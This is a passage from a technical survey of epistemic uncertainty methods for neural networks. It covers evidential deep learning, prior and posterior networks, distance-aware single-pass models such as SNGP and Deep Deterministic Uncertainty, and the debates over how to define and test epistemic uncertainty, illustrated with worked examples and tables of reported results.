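Suppose a network assigns evidence of 8, 1 and 0 to the classes healthy, mild and severe. Adding 1 to each gives the Dirichlet parameters 9, 2 and 1, which sum to S = 12. Dividing the parameters by S gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The uncertainty is the number of classes K divided by S, which is 3/12 = 0.25. This formula is the uncertainty of an opinion in subjective logic, extended to K classes.

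| Evidence | Probabilities | K / S | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.01 |

The last two rows correspond to the untested and the tested coin. The network computes the evidence from the image rather than counting it, so the meaning of the evidence depends entirely on the training. K / S would be a sound measure of ignorance if the evidence were a count.

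### The training loss

For each training image, let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the squared error of the averaged prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Together they equal the expected squared error of a prediction drawn at random from that distribution. If the eye in the example is healthy, the loss is 0.097 + 0.031 = 0.128. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced excessive evidence and less stable training.

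The regulariser penalises misleading evidence:

λ × KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The vector α̃ is a copy of the parameters with the correct class reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes counts. If the eye is healthy, α̃ is (1, 2, 1) and the divergence is 0.27. If it is severely diseased, α̃ is (9, 2, 1) and the divergence is 1.77. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't converge to zero evidence too early.

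Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image the network cannot classify correctly. This aim mixes epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Suppose two classes look identical and the training set contains millions of examples of each. A network that has learned perfectly that the classes look the same should have no epistemic uncertainty. But with λ at 1, the loss is lowest when the evidence for each class is about 0.12, which gives an uncertainty of 0.89.

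In their experiments, the evidential classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary network on handwritten digits (99.3 against 99.4 percent) and more accurate on five classes of CIFAR-10 (83 against 76 percent). When they rotated a handwritten 1, the ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130, while the evidential classifier's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On letters, and on the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training, the evidential classifier's predictive entropy was closer to the maximum than that of dropout, a deep ensemble or several Bayesian networks. The entropy comparison covered only unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how many familiar images an entropy threshold would also flag.

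### Prior networks and posterior networks

Training only on familiar images does not determine what the network outputs for unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales addressed this in 2018 with prior networks, which also train on out-of-distribution examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) describe the loss in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. The loss uses a sharp target for each familiar image, such as Dir(101, 1, 1) for a healthy eye, and the flat target Dir(1, 1, 1) for each out-of-distribution image.

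The first version handled ambiguous images badly. If half the scans of a certain appearance are healthy and half show mild disease, the targets are Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1), which peak at opposite corners. The original loss makes one Dirichlet distribution spread out to cover both peaks, which can reduce accuracy. In 2019, Malinin and Gales reversed the direction of the KL divergence. The best output then becomes Dir(51, 51, 1), which correctly represents high confidence that the two classes are equally likely. The user still has to supply unfamiliar examples for training, and these may not resemble the ones the network later encounters.

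Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, need no such examples. They compute the evidence for class k from a density over the network's internal features:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × density of class k at the input's features

Nₖ is the number of training images in class k. If the training set has 1,000 images of healthy eyes, a density of 0.05 gives evidence of 50, and a density of 0.000001 gives 0.001. The output therefore returns to the flat prior far from the training data, as long as unfamiliar images also have unfamiliar features. The network learns the features and the density together, so more images need not produce more evidence, even though the formula looks like a Bayesian update. With twice as many images, the network could learn features spread over twice the volume, which would halve the density and leave the evidence unchanged.

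### Why minimising a loss removes the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) made the main theoretical objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Let Q be the second-order distribution that a network outputs and q a set of class probabilities drawn from it. Most evidential losses average an ordinary loss over Q:

loss(Q, y) = average over q from Q of loss(q, y)

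This average is linear in Q, so the loss of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their losses. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the total loss over the training data is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the single best q.

For a coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, the average squared error of q = 0.7 is 0.21. The Bayesian posterior under a flat prior, Beta(8, 4), scores 0.228, so minimizing the loss favors complete certainty about 0.7 over the uncertainty that remains after ten flips. This is true for any number of flips. A Dirichlet distribution can only approach a single point as its parameters grow, so the loss has no minimum and the evidence can keep rising throughout training.

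Any spread that remains must come from the regulariser. The standard form adds λ times the KL divergence between Q and the flat distribution, for every training example. With the logarithmic loss, the best output has an exact formula. If f is the observed frequency of heads, it is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

The number of flips does not appear. In the table, the standard deviation of this distribution depends only on λ.

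| Data | Bayesian posterior | No regulariser | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.045 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.045 |

Bayesian inference uses the prior once for the whole dataset, but this loss applies it again for every example, so more data never outweigh it. Setting λ to 1/N for N flips would give the correct posterior, as the first row shows for λ = 0.1. Bengs and colleagues point out that whoever chose λ would then be controlling the uncertainty. In a classifier, the right λ would also differ between inputs, because some resemble thousands of training examples and others only a few.

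### Which losses the objection covers

The result without a regulariser covers every averaged loss that is convex, which includes the squared and logarithmic losses. For regularised losses, Bengs and colleagues offered two further theorems, one for large λ and one for small λ. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. The theorem for small λ is false as a result. But Shen and colleagues proved a stronger version of the other one: for every λ above zero, some spread remains however much data there is. With true class probabilities η, the target of training is

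Dir(1 + η/λ)

They also showed that the reversed loss of prior networks, the loss of posterior networks and a third, variational loss all lead to this target on familiar data, despite their different justifications. The squared loss with the same regulariser also has a fixed target, but that target has no simple formula.

These theorems don't cover Sensoy and colleagues' own regulariser, because it ignores evidence for the correct class. The example of the two identical classes shows that its result, too, depends on noise and λ even with unlimited data.

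Some methods average the predictions first and then apply the loss. This avoids the linearity problem, but the loss then depends only on the mean. Dir(9, 2, 1) and Dir(90, 20, 10) have the same mean and so the same loss, although the second has ten times the total concentration. Training therefore doesn't determine the spread unless a regulariser sets it.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that there seems to be no second-order version of a strictly proper loss, meaning one that forecasters minimise in expectation only by reporting their actual belief Q. A forecaster who draws class probabilities q from Q and then a label from q expects labels with the frequencies given by Q's mean. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) have the same mean, so two forecasters with these beliefs expect the same score from any given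 report, and no loss can make each of them strictly prefer reporting their own belief.

Their formal theorem makes the stronger claim that, under either of two conditions, a loss cannot be proper even in the weaker sense, which only requires the honest report to be among the best. For two classes, the squared error of the averaged prediction is a counterexample, since it meets the first condition and is proper in that sense. But this loss ignores the spread completely, so the practical conclusion still holds.

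The impossibility holds for losses that compare Q with one label at a time. Beliefs that give the same forecast for one coin flip can give different forecasts for two, as in the two-coin example. But most classification datasets have only one label for each image.

### Tests against resampled networks and larger datasets

Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations in 2022, but these support the theory less well than they appear to. For a fair coin and λ = 10, the entropy of the best Q (divided into 1,000 bins) fell from 8.19 bits at 1,000 flips to 6.53 at 10,000 and 4.87 at 100,000. A Bayesian posterior also loses 1.66 bits with each tenfold increase in data. The figures match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, whereas the criticised losses apply it to every example. The simulations do show that the entropy depends heavily on λ. At 1,000 flips, it was 4.87 bits with λ = 0.1 and zero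 with λ = 0.00001.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) built a more direct test in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*. They compare the evidential output with a reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions from ordinary networks trained on fresh samples of the same size. Their problem has one input x and two classes, with the probability of the positive class given by

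0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx)

The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), trained an ordinary network on each set and recorded the range of predictions. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers.

- With the averaged loss and no regulariser, the 95 percent intervals almost vanished, as the theory predicts. In a longer run on 1,000 examples, the beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.
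- With a regulariser of λ = 0.01, the intervals widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no data.
- With the loss applied to the averaged prediction, results varied widely between runs on the same data. A regulariser reduced this variation.

None of the values of λ tried, from 0 to 0.5, brought the output close to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget", a fixed total of epistemic uncertainty over the training examples. The regulariser sets this total regardless of how much uncertainty the data leave.

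Jürgens and colleagues don't regard their reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network and the training method. This dependence matters most above 0.5, where disagreement between ordinary networks also depends on their starting weights. The mismatch in the range from 0 to 0.5 is therefore better evidence against the evidential output.

Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on real-image datasets of different sizes. Accuracy on held-out images rose with more data, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatory estimate, which should stay fixed, changed with λ. This follows from the formula for the target. For a fair coin with unlimited data, the aleatory part should be 1 bit, but the formula gives 0.80 bits with λ = 1, 0.94 with λ = 0.1 and 0.99 with λ = 0.01.

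This makes evidential scores hard to compare across models. In the benchmark *probly* (2026), for example, the final regulariser weight was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, a larger image collection, so an uncertainty of 0.2 would not mean the same thing on the two datasets.

Another objection is that a Dirichlet distribution has only one number, S, for the strength of all its classes, so the mean fixes the relative variances. *Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that the predictions of real networks rarely follow this pattern. In the earlier example of three networks and an unfamiliar eye scan, the variance for "healthy" was 24 times that for "severe". In a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean, it would be 2.75 times as large, whatever the value of S.

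### The case for evidential scores as detectors

Defenders can accept most of this and still use the method. Detection depends only on how inputs rank, and Jürgens and colleagues think this is probably why evidential methods do well at it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to search-engine clicks, treats it as a useful heuristic and relies on an entropy regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of the field, stresses the extra computation that ensembles and sampling require.

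Shen and colleagues explain the success by comparing evidential classifiers with energy-based detectors, which measure the overall size of a network's scores. Softmax discards this information, since scores of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0. Many evidential classifiers use the exponentials of the scores as Dirichlet parameters, so S depends on the scores' overall size. Training raises S for familiar images, and S often stays lower for unfamiliar ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ gave better detection across the range 0.0001 to 0.1. A smaller λ raises the target for S on familiar images, which helps detection but is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

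The AUROCs below come from networks that Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. The last two rows give results for networks trained to imitate a group of other networks.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Prior network, reversed loss | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
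| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 |
| Imitation of an ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 |
| Imitation of networks trained on random subsets | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 |

The evidential classifier detected house numbers well without being trained on any unfamiliar images. The prior network was trained on some and still did worse, and Shen and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on the architecture. A later variant of the posterior network had an AUROC of 0.178 on house numbers, far below guessing, although using another measure of spread raised this to 0.670. The evidential classifier was less reliable on a harder task, with networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on house numbers was then 0.687, compared with 0.781 for the imitation of an ensemble.

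### Repairs

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault to treating one set of trained weights as certain. They instead generate uncertainty about the weights by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then summarise it by training one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the others' predictions. Bengs and colleagues' objection doesn't apply, because this last network learns from a spread of probabilities instead of single labels. Its mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should. Prediction still takes one pass, but training takes much more computation, and detection kept improving as the number of networks rose from 5 to 100.

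DAPPr, a 2026 method, also starts from uncertainty about the weights. According to *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), it assigns each setting of the weights a degree of possibility. It then gives each prediction the highest possibility of any setting that produces it, and trains a network to approximate the result with a Dirichlet-shaped function. The method is closer to the relative-likelihood sets of Löhr and colleagues than to ordinary evidential training.

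Other proposals keep a single network and change the loss or the prior. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the Dirichlet parameters from Bayes' rule with a general prior, so the evidence is added to a chosen number instead of always to one. With a prior of 0.1 per class, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. Changing the prior doesn't by itself make the evidence a count of relevant examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends the original method's high uncertainty away from the training data as a design choice. On that view, K / S is a cautious default for unfamiliar inputs, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures what the data left uncertain.

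In *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025) combined densities with outlier training to find unexpected objects in road scenes. Their network outputs a beta distribution for each pixel, with evidence for "familiar" and "unfamiliar". Training raises the distribution's variance on objects pasted in from other photographs. They added this signal to an existing detector, RPL, and measured the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

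| Road-scene test | RPL alone | With the beta signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 0.85 percent | 1.03 percent |
| Fishyscapes, lost cargo | 4.76 percent | 3.53 percent |
| SMIYC, anomalies | 7.18 percent | 6.87 percent |
| SMIYC, obstacles | 0.09 percent | 0.11 percent |

False alarms fell on two of the four tests and rose slightly on the other two. Precision averaged over all thresholds improved by 0.7 to 1.3 points on every test except obstacles. The gains are small because RPL was already a strong detector trained on the same kind of pasted objects. The variance of the beta distribution is also trained to respond to outliers here, so a low value is weak evidence of how many similar road scenes the network has seen.

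## Networks that measure distance from the training data

Posterior networks can flag an unfamiliar image only if the image's features also differ from those of the training images. The features are the numbers that a network's last hidden layer passes to its output layer. If distances between features reflected distances between inputs, an ordinary network could indicate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass, without an ensemble.

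A softmax output alone can't measure distance from the training data, since it typically becomes more confident far from the data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) derives what a network should predict to minimise its worst-case loss if the labels outside its training domain could be anything. It should average its trained prediction with equal class probabilities, weighting the trained prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. This would give too low a probability of failure for the overheated electronic component, which is certain to fail.

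### Feature collapse

Suppose two classes lie in a plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The first coordinate separates them, so a network can discard the second coordinate without losing accuracy. The point (2, 6) is far from all the training data, but the network then gives it the same feature, 2, as the centre of the second class. No score computed from that feature can distinguish the two points. Mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones is called feature collapse.

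van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the effect in a trained network. They used two clusters like these and tracked a grid of unrelated points through the network. It squeezed almost the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes. A second network, with the two constraints described next, kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

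### Spectral normalisation and residual connections

Spectral normalisation limits the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a distance. At each training step, the program estimates the norm λ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, the program multiplies the matrix by c/λ.

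A layer that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. With c = 0.9, the program multiplies both factors by 0.3, which gives 0.9 and 0.15. The layer can no longer stretch anything, but it shrinks the second coordinate more than before. After ten such layers, the points (2, 0) and (2, 6) would be 0.00000003 apart.

Residual connections prevent this by adding each layer's input back to its output:

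h(x) = x + g(x)

If g multiplies distances by at most α, with α below 1, it can cancel only part of the distance that the x term preserves. Two inputs at distance d therefore end up between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. In the example, the second coordinate is now multiplied by 1.15 instead of 0.15. A map with such lower and upper limits is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small, meaningless changes to an image from moving its features far.

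The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.9 and ten blocks, the lower limit is 0.1¹⁰ and the upper limit is 613, so the limits allow almost any distortion.

Image networks usually have no guarantee of preserving distances between inputs. Smith, Huang and colleagues prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that no network with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz over all inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used reduces them to 640 features. Most practitioners also set the limit above 1 because that works better. Smith and colleagues partly explain why the method still helps. Under some conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of images, which survive the reduction in resolution. Two images that differ only in fine texture can still end up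 with nearly identical features.

### SNGP: variance that grows with distance

Liu and colleagues combined both constraints with a new output layer in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values. In SNGP, the scores of two inputs whose features are a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2).

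The variance of a score starts at 1 and falls near training examples. A simple case has n examples with identical features and numerical labels with a noise variance of 1. At distance d from them, the variance is

1 − exp(−d²) × n / (n + 1)

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with 1 example | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Variance with 100 examples | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

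More data reduces the variance nearby but hardly affects it at distance 3. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but neither fixed-rate dropout nor the standard evidential loss produces this behavior.

An exact Gaussian process on 50,000 images would require a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP instead passes the features through 1,024 random cosine functions, written φ, and fits a linear model to the results. The covariance matrix Σ of that model's weights for one class follows from

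Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training images, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the class and I is the identity matrix. The variance of a new image's score is φᵀΣφ. To obtain class probabilities, the program averages the softmax output over this spread of scores.

On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 for an ensemble of ten networks. Its area under the precision-recall curve for detecting house numbers was 0.990, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble. Spectral normalisation alone scored 0.974 and the Gaussian process alone scored 0.976, so the two parts work better together. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it doesn't capture uncertainty about which of several quite different solutions training might have reached.

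The cosine functions cause another problem. The linear model that uses them has a fixed number of weights, and enough data will determine all of them. The variance then approaches zero everywhere, even far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data, where SNGP was very uncertain in the gap with 1,000 examples but as certain there as elsewhere with a million.

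DUE summarises the data with a small set of learned reference points, which preserves the variance in the gap. The DUE paper also tested an earlier method of the same type with and without the bi-Lipschitz constraint. That method's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. However, the unconstrained version used a different architecture without residual connections, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

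### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty: one score for each kind

SNGP's usual score mixes epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, measure them separately. They train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Afterwards, they compute the mean and covariance of the training features in each class, which gives one Gaussian density per class. The density of a new image's features z is

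q(z) = Σₖ q(z | class k) × q(class k)

Low density signals epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatory uncertainty. If the two classes in the plane are equally common and have unit variance in each direction, and the features preserve both coordinates, the scores are:

| Input | Density | Softmax entropy (bits) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.080 | 0.004 | Familiar and clear |
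| (0, 0) | 0.022 | 1 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (2, 6) | 0.000000001 | 0.004 | Unfamiliar |

The entropy matters only where the density is high enough. At (2, 6) the entropy is as low as at the centre of the class, but no training data supports that confidence.

Bayes' rule could also turn the class densities into class probabilities, without a softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because one mixture of Gaussians generally can't be both the best classifier and the best density model. The best classifier maximises the probability of the labels given the features, while the best density model maximises the probability of the features themselves.

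### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones, and used images of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values on clothing covered almost the whole range. Feature density separated clothing from digits when the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation. In two older architectures without them, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped. Density did not distinguish clear from ambiguous digits, so the method needs both scores.

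They then used each method to choose which images to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Choosing images with low density raised the classifier's accuracy to 70 percent with 240 labelled images. Choosing by softmax entropy never raised it above about 50 percent, because this method tends to select ambiguous digits, and training on those improves the classifier little.

The detection results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also strong for 2021. The table gives AUROCs.

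| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP, predictive entropy | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

A single network matched an ensemble of five. The comparison may understate SNGP's performance, because Liu and colleagues had used a score based on the overall size of the class scores, which they found worked better than entropy. Feature density was less successful on ImageNet. Its AUROC against a difficult set of unfamiliar images was 0.594, ahead of 0.555 for an ensemble of three but not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

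As with dropout, duplicating every training image would leave the density score unchanged, but it would lower the variance of a Gaussian process. Mukhoti and colleagues found that density rose as they trained on larger parts of Dirty-MNIST, but the rise must have come from changes in the features or a better fit.

### Features that the task never taught

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that feature distance can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes and an unfamiliar class may differ in other ways. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and a feature-distance score had an AUROC of 0.537. Spectral normalisation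 would probably not fix this, since photographs of cats and dogs are not far apart in pixel space either.

Li and colleagues also estimated how well any feature-based score could perform. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, using examples of both, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier made errors on difficult datasets. Distance scores did worse because they count every direction in feature space, including those that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked for one unfamiliar dataset were often wrong for another.

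A further result challenges the use of density as a measure of ignorance. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet network and found that detection steadily improved as they made the fit worse by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix.

### Poor calibration under shift

A score can detect unfamiliar images without indicating which predictions are wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether distance-based scores are higher when predictions are wrong. They call this calibration, although it depends only on the order of the scores. One test used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. In another, the network classified every pixel of simulated driving scenes as the light faded and the rain grew heavier. The AUROCs below measure how well the scores separate wrong predictions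 from correct ones.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, density | 0.673 | 0.467 |

The density score was worse than softmax entropy on the photographs and worse than guessing on the driving scenes. The classifiers were about equally accurate, so the score caused the poor results. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. SNGP did better, probably because its score comes from its class predictions. Stronger distance constraints did not reliably improve calibration or detection.

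Defenders of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty can partly answer the criticism by replying that density was never meant to predict every error, since many errors come from ambiguity. The method provides softmax entropy for those, and *probly* uses only that entropy to select which of the method's predictions to withhold. But the errors in these tests increased because the images had changed, and an epistemic score should have helped to identify them.

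*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that better features help more than stricter constraints. Pretraining on ImageNet raised DUE's average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets from 80.0 to 90.2. The bi-Lipschitz constraint improved detection on simple tasks, mostly through the residual connections, but not significantly on harder ones. The constraint could also reduce accuracy on shifted data. For example, a digit classifier that has to preserve colour may rely on it and fail when the colours change.

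More recent tests also give mixed results. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), adding both constraints to a small network raised an ensemble's detection score on house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628, but did not fix a score that used no labels. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests whether such gains come from preserving distances or from extra regularisation.

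### Distance in pretrained features

Recent work mostly measures distance in the features of a large pretrained network, without retraining it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 ImageNet models with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean relative to their usual spread. This method uses one covariance matrix for all classes, whereas Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits one per class. They note that separate Gaussians for each class have not worked at this scale without changes to training. One likely reason is that a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has more than 500,000 distinct entries, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class.

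More accurate classifiers were not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, one model with 87.1 percent accuracy accepted 58.2 percent of unfamiliar ones, while another with 84.5 percent accuracy accepted only 31.3 percent. Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied far more in the first model than they would under a Gaussian. Images with short feature vectors, such as plain black squares, looked familiar regardless of their content. Dividing each vector by its length improved detection consistently across the models, and the best one then accepted 18.4 percent of unfamiliar images.

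Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, apply the density idea to vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared feature space. Their argument for treating low density as epistemic uncertainty has three steps:

- Features in sparse regions come from inputs that are rare in the training data.
- Training has done little to limit how strongly the output for a rare input depends on the exact weights.
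- Uncertainty about the weights therefore causes more uncertainty about that output.

As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, the first step assumes that the network preserves density, which it may not do because it compresses its input. The assumption fails under feature collapse. They report a near-perfect correlation between their score and prediction error. But they estimate density from a separate collection of captioned images, so the score may also flag images that are rare in that collection but were common in the model's original training data.

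*GeoFlowVLM* (2026) extends the idea by scoring the image together with the text of its predicted class. A familiar image can still receive a high uncertainty score if it is an unusual match for that text.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian processes instead of densities. It replaces the network's fixed activation functions with Gaussian processes whose means equal the original functions, so the predictions stay the same. The variance at each unit depends on the nearest stored activations from the training data, and a single forward pass carries these variances to the output. The method requires no retraining, but it still measures distance in the features the network has already learned.

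## Tests of whether the two estimates are really separate

The spread of a Dirichlet distribution, distance from the training data and disagreement between networks can give different estimates of epistemic uncertainty for the same input. Finding out which estimate is best requires a true value to compare them with, and researchers disagree about what that value should be.

### Three candidates for the true value

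Bayesian work usually defines epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the model's posterior. Risk-based work defines it as regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probabilities. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) averages the regret over all functions that remain plausible given the training data.

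Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 flips, and a crude model predicts 0.5 for every coin. If q is the true chance of heads, the model's regret under squared error is (0.5 − q)². With a flat prior, the posterior for q is Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.667 and variance 0.017.

| Definition | If the true chance is 0.5 | If the true chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's own posterior | 0 | 0 |
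| Regret | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average regret over plausible chances | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The average regret has two parts:

variance of q + (prediction − mean of q)² = 0.017 + 0.028 = 0.045

Wizgall and colleagues call the second part the deployment gap. It disappears if the model predicts the mean.

Posterior spread and regret can both mislead as measures of epistemic uncertainty. The crude model's posterior has no spread because the model has nothing to adjust, yet its prediction ignores the data. Similarly, an ensemble of straight lines fitted to a curve can agree closely and still be wrong. Regret is zero if the coin happens to be fair, although ten flips can't establish that it is. Measured by regret, even a lucky guess about an untested coin would count as complete knowledge.

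Average regret depends on the prior. For an untested coin and a prediction of 0.5, average regret is 0.083 under a flat prior and 0.0025 under a Beta(50, 50) prior, which suits ordinary coins better. A tester who used the flat prior for ordinary coins would set the target about 34 times too high. Nobody knows the right prior for photographs.

Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks against another reference, the variation in predictions across fresh training sets. This variation doesn't reflect the peculiarities of the training set actually used. If a hospital's sample happens to contain no children, but most samples of that size would include some, the reference understates the uncertainty about a child's scan.

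Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that for an exact Bayesian model with the right prior, the posterior spread equals the average regret, as long as the measure of spread matches the loss. The two differ for real networks, because their training is approximate and their implicit prior may not match the world.

### Is the two-way split well defined?

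In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the two kinds of uncertainty are not really separate. They list nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. The schools disagree, for example, about whether a belief split between "always heads" and "always tails" has high or low epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues criticised mutual information on this point. For researchers who measure the density of the training data, the answer depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

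Definitions of aleatory uncertainty conflict too. If a model is too simple for the data, some researchers count the resulting error as aleatory, because more data won't remove it, and others count it as epistemic, because a more flexible model would. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the total minus the aleatory part, this conflict affects both terms.

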